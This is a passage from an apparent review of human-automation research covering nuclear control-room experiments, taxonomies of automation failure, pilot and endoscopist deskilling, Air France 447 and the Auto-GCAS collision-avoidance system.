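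Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that dealt only with taking back control, so their averages contain no direct evidence on recovery from failure. De Winter and colleagues reviewed responses to critical events, but the studies were too varied to average. In one simulator study, the car ahead braked hard and the automation failed without warning. With highly automated driving, 43% of drivers passed the point where a collision became unavoidable, compared with 22% with adaptive cruise control. This fits the lumberjack effect, and unlike a τ, the two percentages could serve as rough estimates of recovery when calculating expected harm.

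Other studies found no difference, and the time drivers had to respond seems to explain much of the variation. When a system failed two seconds before a bend, with a warning only at the moment of failure, none of five drivers kept the car on the road. When drivers who were not paying attention heard a warning five or seven seconds before reaching a stationary object, they avoided it. With only five seconds, they checked their mirrors less and were more likely to brake than to steer around it. An earlier warning can thus reduce the effects of a failure without changing the degree of automation, if the car can detect the problem early enough.

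## Tests with professional operators in realistic simulators

The evidence for the lumberjack effect comes mostly from experiments with students, and the effect may not hold for professional operators. Professionals know how their equipment tends to fail, and they often have colleagues beside them who can catch a mistake.

In the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, the 4 experiments that did not use students gave different results from the other 14. For routine performance, the average τ was +0.51 overall, but about +0.66 in the 12 student studies and +0.05 in the other 4. For situation awareness, it was −0.29 overall, but about −0.40 in 8 student studies and 0 in the other 3. The gap could reflect expertise or sample size. One of the non-student studies had six participants, and another had three at each level of automation. Samples that small rarely produce significant differences,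 so their scores are often zero whatever the true effect.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can each make an aircraft stall, but they require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two aids for this problem in a flight simulator. A status display showed the pilot where ice had formed, and a command display showed how to respond. In the four-stage model, the status display automates analysis, and the command display automates the decision at about level 4.

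Twenty-seven airline pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had no aid. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than pilots with no aid, and their performance fell most with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Crocoll and Coury had found in a laboratory task that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information. Sarter and Schroeder found the same among pilots doing their own job, so their study is the most direct support from professionals for automating information more highly than decisions. Its main weakness is the small number of pilots in each group.

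Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft choosing their own routes. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better (*p* = .01) and had a lower workload. When it missed a conflict, they tended to detect it less well than controllers working by hand, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = .14). The controllers always worked with the unreliable aid last, when they had the most practice, which may have hidden part of the harm.

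The controllers' results are in the predicted direction, but the study compared an aid with no aid, so it provides little evidence about stages. The meta-analysis's score of zero for the study on situation awareness is not evidence either, because Metzger and Parasuraman did not test awareness directly.

### Assigning levels to real work

A stronger challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from nuclear control rooms. The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, has studied operators and automation in realistic plant simulators since the 1990s. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, reanalysed data from four of its older studies. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they described the four studies as steps on a "road to disillusionment".

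The first step was a 1998 study that compared high and low automation in simple and complex situations. Its designers believed that the level of automation is so closely tied to the work in real life that separating them makes the results artificial. So they looked for realistic scenarios that already involved much or little automation and adjusted them to fit the study, rather than varying the automation on the same task. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed and classified six scenarios.

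The study design kept the work realistic, but operators faced different events under high and low automation, so a difference in their performance could have come from the events or from the level of automation. The reanalysis gave ambiguous results, and Jamieson and Skraaning wondered whether the experts had classified the scenarios correctly.

The researchers tried to check this by counting what the equipment had done. The simulated plant had five kinds of automatic device, including controllers that regulate values such as temperature and pressure, and protections that keep safety-critical values within limits. For each scenario, the researchers had figures on how many devices were active, for how long, and how often operators did a device's work by hand. They combined these figures into many indexes. One was the number of automatic activities minus the number of manual replacements, and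 another was the same subtraction using durations.

An invented example shows why the choice of index matters:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic activities | 10, lasting 20 minutes in total | 6, lasting 40 minutes in total |
| Manual replacements | 2, lasting 15 minutes in total | 5, lasting 10 minutes in total |
| Index based on numbers | 10 − 2 = 8 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Index based on durations | 20 − 15 = 5 minutes | 40 − 10 = 30 minutes |

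Scenario A is more automated when measured by number, and scenario B when measured by duration. Jamieson and Skraaning had the same problem with the six real scenarios. They could not reproduce the experts' classification, and they could justify almost any classification by choosing a suitable index. They asked whether the level of automation is an abstraction with no basis in reality.

Parasuraman and colleagues assigned levels of automation to single functions, such as detecting conflicts between aircraft. The Halden team wanted one level for a whole scenario in which many functions ran at once, and there is no obvious way to combine the levels of those functions. This does not refute the four-stage model, since Parasuraman and colleagues never claimed that it gives an overall level. But anyone who wants to say that one control room is more automated than another needs an overall level,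 and the 1998 study suggests that the result depends on how they calculate it.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a working group on cockpit automation, which found that several airlines had first based their policy on a simple ladder of levels. But pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently, in combinations that do not fall into any order. With experience, the airlines dropped the ladder and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

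The other example is from oil drilling, where a technical group on automation spent five or six meetings on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and on Endsley and Kaber's levels. At a 2014 workshop, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone there found the idea useful, and nobody did.

Most of this criticism concerns a single ladder, which the 2000 model had already replaced with four. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that researchers could use a separate hierarchy for each stage or system function, but object that the result would describe individual systems and no longer yield general predictions. The objection is fair, because a hospital can use a profile to compare two versions of its sepsis program, but not to decide how much weight to give a result from an air traffic simulator.

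### Looking for operators who are out of the loop

In a 2009 Halden study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half reactor power while doing the basic monitoring. The operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, and they had to assist it when something failed. These conditions should have put the operators out of the loop if high automation has that effect on professionals.

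Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data in stages for moments when operators were out of the loop. They looked for unusually low scores on situation awareness and task performance. They also used video, simulator logs, and interviews with the crews. In addition, a process expert had pressed a button during the runs whenever a crew seemed to fall out of the loop or return to it. The search left 17 probable events. Experts on the plant then examined each one and did not find the expected harm to performance.

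This counts against the idea that high automation regularly leaves trained operators lost, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller effects. The study varied the displays, the staffing and the complexity of the scenarios but not the level of automation, so it does not show how the same crews would have performed with less automation. A search for unusual moments would also miss a slight delay that affected every crew.

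### Two experiments on automated procedures

Two experiments from around 2002 varied the level of automation while keeping the task the same. Nuclear operators work through written procedures step by step. A computer can display the steps, check the plant readings that each step requires, or carry out the steps itself. The researchers compared several versions of such a system, and Jamieson and Skraaning used the four stages of the 2000 model to describe the differences.

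One experiment used a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. In routine conditions, participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures (*p* < .014). The level of automation had no significant effect on their handling of failures, their situation awareness or their workload. The results therefore showed the benefit that the lumberjack effect predicts, but not the costs.

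Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants in this French experiment in two ways. Their summary table lists licensed operators, as it does for the other experiment, but in their discussion they say that most participants were engineers, and that participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the procedure system. They offer this as a possible reason for the missing effects, so it is probably the accurate description, and the experiment is not really a test of professional operators. The sample was also tiny. If each person used all three versions, the published test statistic implies six participants.

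The other experiment, at Halden, did use licensed operators. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) presents it as a direct test of the lumberjack effect. Eight three-person crews each completed four scenarios, one by hand and one with each of three increasingly automated versions of the procedure system.

In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The best response was to close a separate block valve. A disturbance followed, such as the loss of a cooling pump, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both events activated the pressure relief system again, so the stuck valve kept causing problems until the crew dealt with it.

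| Measure | Lumberjack prediction for more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better (*p* = .05 across the four versions, .01 for a steady trend) |
| Response time and task performance after the valve failed | Worse | No significant difference |
| Workload | Lower | No significant difference |
| Operators' ratings of being out of the loop | Worse, if the ratings count | Worse (*p* < .01) |
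| Operators' ratings of how well they cooperated with the automation | None | Worse (*p* = .01) |

The rise in situation awareness is the most surprising result. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

### The exchange of 2020

In the same issue of the journal, Wickens and colleagues published a reply with five objections. Three of its four authors had co-written the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and maintained their conclusion.

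In the Halden scenarios, a valve stuck while the procedure system kept working as designed. Wickens and colleagues argued that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, as when the system becomes unavailable, suggests a wrong step or fails to report a critical state. A working aid for fault management might well help people manage faults better.

This is the most serious of the five objections, though it is not decisive. The crews did have to take over from a procedure that could not continue, and much real automation fails this way, by meeting a condition it cannot handle. But a procedure that stops makes it obvious that something is wrong, so the experiment shows little about silent failures or wrong advice, where the laboratory evidence of harm is strongest. Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have been unsure how to classify the result. In 2018 they listed the task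 performance finding under routine work, and in 2020 they reported it as performance after a failure.

The Halden experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both the benefits and the costs that the lumberjack effect predicts. The predicted costs can still be tested on their own, and an experiment that looks for them and does not find them counts against that part of the prediction.

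The researchers measured awareness by asking operators after each scenario to rate how important eight plant parameters had been, then scoring whether the ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed, which a test such as SAGAT would measure.

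Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire as a compromise, because freezing a realistic simulation to test operators' awareness interrupts their work. An earlier Halden method, which tracked whether operators looked at the important displays, had agreed moderately well with a freeze test (correlations of about 0.5 in two studies) but took too much labour to score. The questionnaire was meant to measure the same attention to important information with far less labour. They also noted that the meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures of awareness quite freely.

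The charge of a double standard is fair, since the meta-analysis counted even missed failures as signs of poor awareness, but that does not make the questionnaire a better measure. Operators answered it at the end, when they may have understood events that had confused them half an hour earlier. The result shows that more automation did not stop crews from learning which parameters mattered, but it does not show how much they knew when the valve stuck.

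In their own ratings, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as the procedures became more automated. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the most direct evidence on the question. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lumberjack effect makes no prediction about how operators feel, and that unfamiliarity with a new system or a dislike of automation could explain the ratings.

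Ratings are weak evidence of what operators knew, as earlier studies of controllers had shown, but they may still indicate risk. Experienced people often sense that a way of working leaves them little spare capacity before their performance suffers, and the performance of eight crews in a handful of scenarios might never decline.

With only eight crews, a comparison of two versions has a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of more than one standard deviation. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the original tests of response time and task performance may have been underpowered. They then added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series, which they calculated gave a power of 0.94, and still found no significant effect (*p* = .78 and .70).

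The larger analysis makes a big effect unlikely, but it cannot rule out a modest one, because power always refers to an effect of a particular size and a high *p*-value does not measure how well the data support "no difference". A Bayes factor would measure that support more directly by comparing how well the data fit an effect and no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning have been wary of Bayes factors because the result depends partly on what the researchers assume beforehand.

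Another weakness of the experiment is that every scenario contained a stuck relief valve, so crews had reason to expect one after the first run. Even with practice, though, some crews never found the block valve solution, and others found it late or failed to apply it again when the circumstances changed.

Jamieson and Skraaning treat the lumberjack effect as a general law about people and automation, which a single well-run experiment in a realistic setting can contradict. Its defenders can instead treat it as a claim that more automation makes trouble after a failure more likely, in which case one null result is unsurprising. This probabilistic reading is easier to believe but less useful, because a designer needs to know how much more likely trouble becomes, and in what kind of work.

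### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute over the stuck valve depended on the meaning of "automation failure", a term that researchers had hardly defined. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that very narrow and very broad definitions both limit what models of human performance can explain, and used three aviation events to show that the narrow definition leaves out important cases.

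The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are the clearest illustration. As Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, puts it, the automation worked according to its design, but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. Under a narrow definition, nothing in the automation had failed. Under a definition that counts any unexpected behaviour, almost every mishap would qualify. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification in between:

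| Category | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation itself breaks down | Programming errors, faulty hardware, loss of power |
| Systemic failure | The automation runs, but its links with the rest of the system cause trouble | A faulty sensor triggers erratic behaviour; two automatic systems work against each other; automation hides a failing component |
| Interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people who use it | Hidden modes, misleading advice, blocking of a critical action |
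| Human or organisational slip | People set up, understand or manage the automation badly | Accidental activation, too little training, unsuitable policies |

Skraaning and Jamieson separated the slips from the rest, which they called automation-induced challenges. The stuck valve at Halden comes closest to a systemic failure, but it fits that category only loosely because the procedure system stopped instead of carrying on.

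Systemic failures matter for the four-stage model because they spread from one stage to the next. A bad sensor reading is an acquisition error, but if analysis, decision and action are also highly automated, it can affect the controls before a person has judged it. Keeping a person at the decision stage, as the 2000 paper advised, gives some protection.

The classification drew fifteen published commentaries, many of which argued that it left something out. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) offered a complementary scheme based on an older distinction between skilled, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Nancy Cooke wanted failures to be considered within a whole system of several people and machines. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*,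 Chiou (2024) doubted how far the concept can be extended as the boundaries of the system expand, and favoured allowing several definitions to coexist.

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) makes the more practical criticism that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how the interface should show what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed. That may be the most useful response for a designer, but it assumes that a good display would help equally in each kind of failure, which nobody has tested.

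No experiment has shown that people respond differently to the classification's different types of failure, such as an elementary failure and a systemic one with similar consequences. If they respond alike, the classification is mainly useful for inventing realistic scenarios. Otherwise, the pooled laboratory results cover only part of the problem, because most laboratory automation simply stops or gives a wrong answer for no visible reason.

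Research on automated driving suggests that studies usually test a narrow range of failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed studies of vehicle automation and fitted 93 of the failures in them into the classification. The large majority involved unexpected or hidden modes, often in similar scenarios where the driver had to take over. Only two studies used a systemic failure.

### Newer control-room experiments

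Skraaning's current experiments at Halden address this gap. They use a simulator of a small modular reactor, a compact type of nuclear plant, in which the automation continues toward its goals without information about process failures, masks those failures from the operator, or works against other automatic systems. The experiments aim to find out whether these automation failures harm performance and safety, and then to test ways of helping operators deal with them. Participants work alone, which is cheaper than assembling crews and also removes one of the main differences between a control room and a laboratory.

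Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency operating procedures for nuclear plants. People using the more automated versions performed better and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness was worse. The lumberjack effect predicts all three results. The fall in awareness contradicts the Halden result, although both experiments moved from manual procedures towards automated ones. Differences in the tasks or in how the researchers measured awareness could explain the conflict.

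Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, defined a series of degrees of automation for control tasks and compared them in a simulated steam generator task. Two of the higher degrees, the seventh ("consensual operation") and the eighth ("high automation"), had the best combined effectiveness. If consensual operation means that the machine acts once the operator agrees, it corresponds to about level 5 on the ten-level scale, one step above the usual limit for risky decisions. However, smooth everyday control can produce a high combined score, so the score alone is a poor guide to how people cope with a failure.

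Simplified simulations in the nuclear field do produce the laboratory pattern. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) used a mock chemical plant simple enough for psychology students to run, and found that more automation improved normal operation but worsened awareness and the response to faults. The industry therefore does not explain why the Halden crews differed. The remaining possible explanations are the operators' expertise, the realism of the work, the kind of failure and the measures, and no experiment has yet separated them.

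### What a fair test would need

A fair test would take one function in a realistic job, such as following a procedure, and vary its stage and level while keeping everything else the same. The Halden procedure experiment shows that this is possible without making the work artificial. Testing a single function also avoids having to assign one level to a whole scenario. Researchers would need to measure how crews perform while the automation works and after it fails. They would also have to test failures that visibly stop the automation, failures that produce wrong advice, and failures that begin with bad data from elsewhere.

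Surprise is harder to arrange, because each crew can test only one version of the automation before it starts to expect failures. If the true difference between two versions were the moderate one that Griffiths and colleagues found among students (*d* = 0.46), researchers would need about 75 crews for each version, or 450 operators in total with three to a crew, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. About 39 crews would be enough if every crew used both versions and crews' results on the two versions correlated at 0.5, but most of the surprise would be gone by the second run. Eight crews took part at Halden, far fewer than either design needs.

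Researchers are unlikely to gather 150 crews for one experiment, but licensed operators regularly return to simulators for training. A plant could include a single unannounced failure in those sessions and pool the results over several years. The crews would be using automation they already knew from work, whereas the Halden operators were new to the systems they tested.

A cheaper approach is to find out which laboratory results carry over to professional operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator to check the findings. Researchers could do the same with stages of automation. If wrong recommendations reduced the performance of novices and former operators by about the same amount, researchers could settle finer questions with novices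 alone.

Researchers should also state before the test how large a difference would have to be to matter. A 12-second delay in closing a valve hardly matters if the plant allows ten minutes, so researchers could aim to show that the true delay is well under a minute. An experiment can support that claim, but not the claim that automation makes no difference at all.

Finally, researchers who test crews have to decide whose awareness to measure. The 2000 model describes a single operator, but a control room has several, and one may follow the automation closely while another loses track of it. Jamieson and Skraaning list design questions that research on levels has not addressed, such as whether one crew member or the whole crew should deal with the automation, and whether operators should face many separate automatic systems or a single one that represents the rest. Two control rooms could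 have the same level of automation at each of the four stages but differ in these respects, and their crews might recover from the same failure at very different speeds.

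## Records from working systems

A simulator session lasts a few hours, while an airline pilot may use the same automation for twenty years. Airlines, hospitals and air forces have records that cover such long periods and include failures too rare to study in experiments. But workplaces don't assign automation at random, so other things that changed at the same time may explain differences in the records.

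### Pilots' skills after years of automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, removing different kinds of automation in turn. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer.

Without the autopilot, the pilots mostly flew well. Even when they also switched off the flight director, which shows what control movements to make, they left the assigned course only once in 48 assignments during the arrival. They missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet five times in 48, compared with once on autopilot, but there were too few errors to show a reliable difference.

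The pilots did much worse when they navigated without the flight management computer and its map. Of the 16 pilots, 15 could still tune a radio beacon and 15 could fly to it, but many then lost track of where they were in the procedure. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must break off the landing. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error.

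In the four-stage model, the autopilot automates action, and the pilots had kept most of the skill it replaces. The flight management computer and its map automate analysis of the aircraft's position and much of the decision about what to do next, and those skills had faded. These findings seem to contradict the life-support experiment, where manual control suffered only when action was automated, but the students in that experiment were beginners, while the pilots had practised hand-flying thoroughly before they relied on an autopilot.

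The pilots' recent practice may also explain part of the contrast. Eleven of the 16 sometimes flew with the autopilot off to maintain their skills, though only two did so without the flight director, and none practised navigating by radio beacon. An older experiment suggests that some flying skills also last longer than others without practice. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They retained their control of the aircraft well but remembered procedures poorly.

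Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, and no record of how well the 16 pilots in the study had navigated earlier. Their best evidence that automation was responsible is that pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Less conscientious pilots might also both daydream more and navigate worse for reasons unrelated to automation.

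Later work was less reassuring about hand-flying. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported that when airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand on basic instruments, recent practice predicted their precision better than total experience did. Hand-flying skill therefore probably fades too, though more slowly.

### Doctors and a polyp detector

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the most discussed study of skill loss in daily work, examined four Polish centres that introduced a computer aid for colonoscopy in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The aid marks suspected growths on the live picture, and the doctor decides what to do about them. The centres were taking part in a trial, so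 they used the aid on some days and not on others.

The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the aid arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, although its true size could be small.

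Disuse is not a convincing explanation either. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and in the second period they still performed 648 colonoscopies without help, only about a fifth fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that people who get used to an aid concentrate less when it is off. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the picture when a detector was running. In a letter to the journal, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov thought that doctors were waiting for the computer's marks instead of searching. This kind of complacency would persist after the machine is switched off, and it could appear within weeks.

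The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from the waiting list. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

The results with the aid switched on make it harder to dismiss the explanation that the new patients simply had fewer adenomas. In the second period, aided doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than unaided doctors had in the same months but lower than unaided doctors had before. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would fall below the old one and the aid would still show a benefit, as happened here. Budzyń and colleagues instead argue that exposure to the aid had made doctors worse at finding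 adenomas without it, so trials that compare aided with unaided colonoscopy may exaggerate the aid's benefit. We cannot tell from the study which explanation is correct.

Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate in both periods, 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. If doctors did become worse at searching, the additional growths they missed were probably mostly less advanced.

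In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the fall but preferred to call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust an aid to spot growths may turn their attention to exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. This is possible, but nobody measured an improvement elsewhere that would offset the loss. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said their study generates hypotheses and does not settle them.

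Two other studies found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years with the aid installed in half of its examination rooms. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian doctors work without an aid, then with one, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that is quicker to record than adenomas because it needs no laboratory test.

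| Study | Doctors | Unaided detection before | Unaided detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4%, on days between aided ones |
| Okumura and colleagues | One centre, no novices | Not comparable | No decline over three years |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2%, after removal of the aid |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3%, after removal of the aid |

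Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the effect in Poland was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. But the doctors in Okumura and colleagues' study also alternated between aided and unaided work, and their unaided detection did not decline, so temporary reliance cannot be the whole explanation.

The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall in detection nearly as large as the one in Poland. The odds ratio for finding a polyp after the aid's removal was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors found no more polyps with the aid than without it (26.7% against 28.3%), so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the aid, but they were still learning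 over a period of about a year and a half, and ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

Okumura's group, in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), concluded that the studies of skill loss differ too much in length, population and method to give a firm answer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning, the Polish study is the only direct evidence of such loss among clinicians. The evidence for skill loss in medicine is therefore a warning that warrants a trial in which some doctors, chosen at random, never use the aid.

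### Is skill loss confined to decisions?

Parasuraman and colleagues expected skill loss mainly from decision automation. The polyp detector highlights part of an image but doesn't choose a treatment, which places it at the information stages. If the Polish finding is right, this kind of aid can make experts worse at unaided work within three months.

Casner and colleagues' pilots show the same pattern, though less clearly, because the flight management computer makes some decisions as well as tracking position. The 1998 panel's example of controllers who stop projecting flight paths in their heads also fits. The simplest rule that fits all three cases is that people lose whichever skill they stop using. The stage matters only because it determines which skill is at risk, such as detection for people who use a detector or drug choice for people who use a program that recommends drugs.

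Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports two other cases. Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Field records like this can cover longer periods than experiments, but the system did so much of the work that the case doesn't show which automated stage caused the loss.

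In the other case, an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. As in the life-support experiment, the assisted group learned less rather than losing a skill they already had.

The harm from skill loss at the information stages depends on how often people have to work without the aid, so skill loss alone does not refute the advice to automate those stages highly. In a letter, van de Sande and colleagues recommended regular practice with the aid off. If the aid raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, the average in 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cited, and a hospital switches it off for one patient in ten, doctors would miss adenomas in about 8 more patients per 1,000. If practice prevents a 6-point loss in unaided detection,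 but the aid is unavailable for only 1% of patients, practice would prevent missed adenomas in less than 1 patient per 1,000. On these figures, practice prevents more misses than it causes only if the aid is unavailable for more than about 13% of patients.

That calculation leaves out a second benefit of practice. A doctor who searches actively may also catch growths that the aid misses, every day the aid is running. Van de Sande and colleagues also allowed for practice in a simulator, which would not harm patients.

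### An autopilot that handed back control

Accident investigators reconstruct in detail what happened when people had to take over from automation. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising over the Atlantic on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots on the flight deck had to fly by hand at night.

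According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

Action was the most important automated stage, because the autopilot was continually making the small corrections that hold an aircraft at its altitude and speed. The crew had chosen the route and altitude, so Parasuraman and colleagues would have accepted this profile. The failure began at the acquisition stage and removed the automation when the pilots' own information was also at its worst. Skraaning and Jamieson's classification treats this as a systemic failure.

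The accident illustrates situation awareness better than it does the other primary criteria. The pilots could not work out what the aircraft was doing, although the altimeter and the warning both gave them evidence. The warning also misled them, because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, and it could start again when the nose came down. The accident illustrates loss of skill less clearly than people often suppose. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there, so they may never have learned the skill.

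An investigation like this can establish the sequence of events but cannot show how often such a handover goes wrong, because investigators study the flights that crashed. The BEA also looked at earlier losses of airspeed readings on similar aircraft, in which the crews had kept control. Nor can an investigation show that pilots with less automated careers would have coped better.

Casner and colleagues' simulator test supplies part of the missing comparison. They made every airspeed display wrong and disabled the messages that would normally announce an instrument failure. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added power. Half of the pilots sorted out the problem after at most two warnings, while the rest had between 4 and 13. Difficulty with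 this failure was therefore common among experienced pilots, and the Air France crew were unusual mainly in never recovering. The test cannot show how much of the difficulty came from automation, since pilots might always have found false airspeed readings confusing.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The service record of Auto-GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, tests the exception for emergencies. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the US Air Force tested the system, the autopilot acts the instant the predicted path touches the mapped terrain, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up at about 5 g until it is clear. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time.

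The US Air Force began using the system on its F-16s in 2014. The published counts of rescues vary with their date and source:

- In 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved.
- Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the manufacturer, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.
- In April 2022, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), the Air Force Safety Center counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

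The F-22 cases show how little time a pilot has to act. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes an aircraft near Alaska that was diving at 42 degrees and about 800 miles per hour while its pilot looked for another aircraft. The system took over at 4,520 feet above the sea and levelled out at 1,730 feet. The aircraft was losing nearly 800 feet a second, so it was less than six seconds from the water when the system took over. The same recovery would have failed if it had begun little more than two seconds later. A warning, or a suggestion at level 4, given at the same moment would have left the pilot only about two seconds to notice it, believe it and act.

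In two other cases, pilots lost consciousness from the force of a turn and could not act. They came round during the automatic pull-up and, the Safety Center told Popular Science, helped to complete the recovery. The aircraft also has a button that a disoriented pilot can press to start an automatic recovery. The person then decides and the machine acts, the arrangement Parasuraman and colleagues preferred for risky decisions. But the button cannot help a pilot who is unconscious or does not realise that the aircraft is diving. The Safety Center named disorientation as the most common cause of the dangerous dives.

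The system also avoids the usual problem with alarms for rare events, which is that most are false. About 600 F-16s had it, and it made 12 rescues in seven and a half years, or roughly one for every 375 aircraft-years. A detector that acted early would nearly always interrupt a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. Auto-GCAS waits until the last moment, when pilots who are in control have already pulled up and most of those who remain need it. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, states the same principle as a design rule, that the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise follow.

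The counts still have weaknesses as evidence. A "save" is a judgement about what would have happened without the system, and a few of the pilots might have recovered alone. According to The EurAsian Times, Lockheed Martin recognises only one of the three F-22 cases. DefenceTalk reported an original forecast that the system would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet. By 2022 the count of F-16s was close to 14, and the manufacturer's count of people was above 10. Either such dives are more common than the planners thought or the counts include some aircraft that would have survived anyway.

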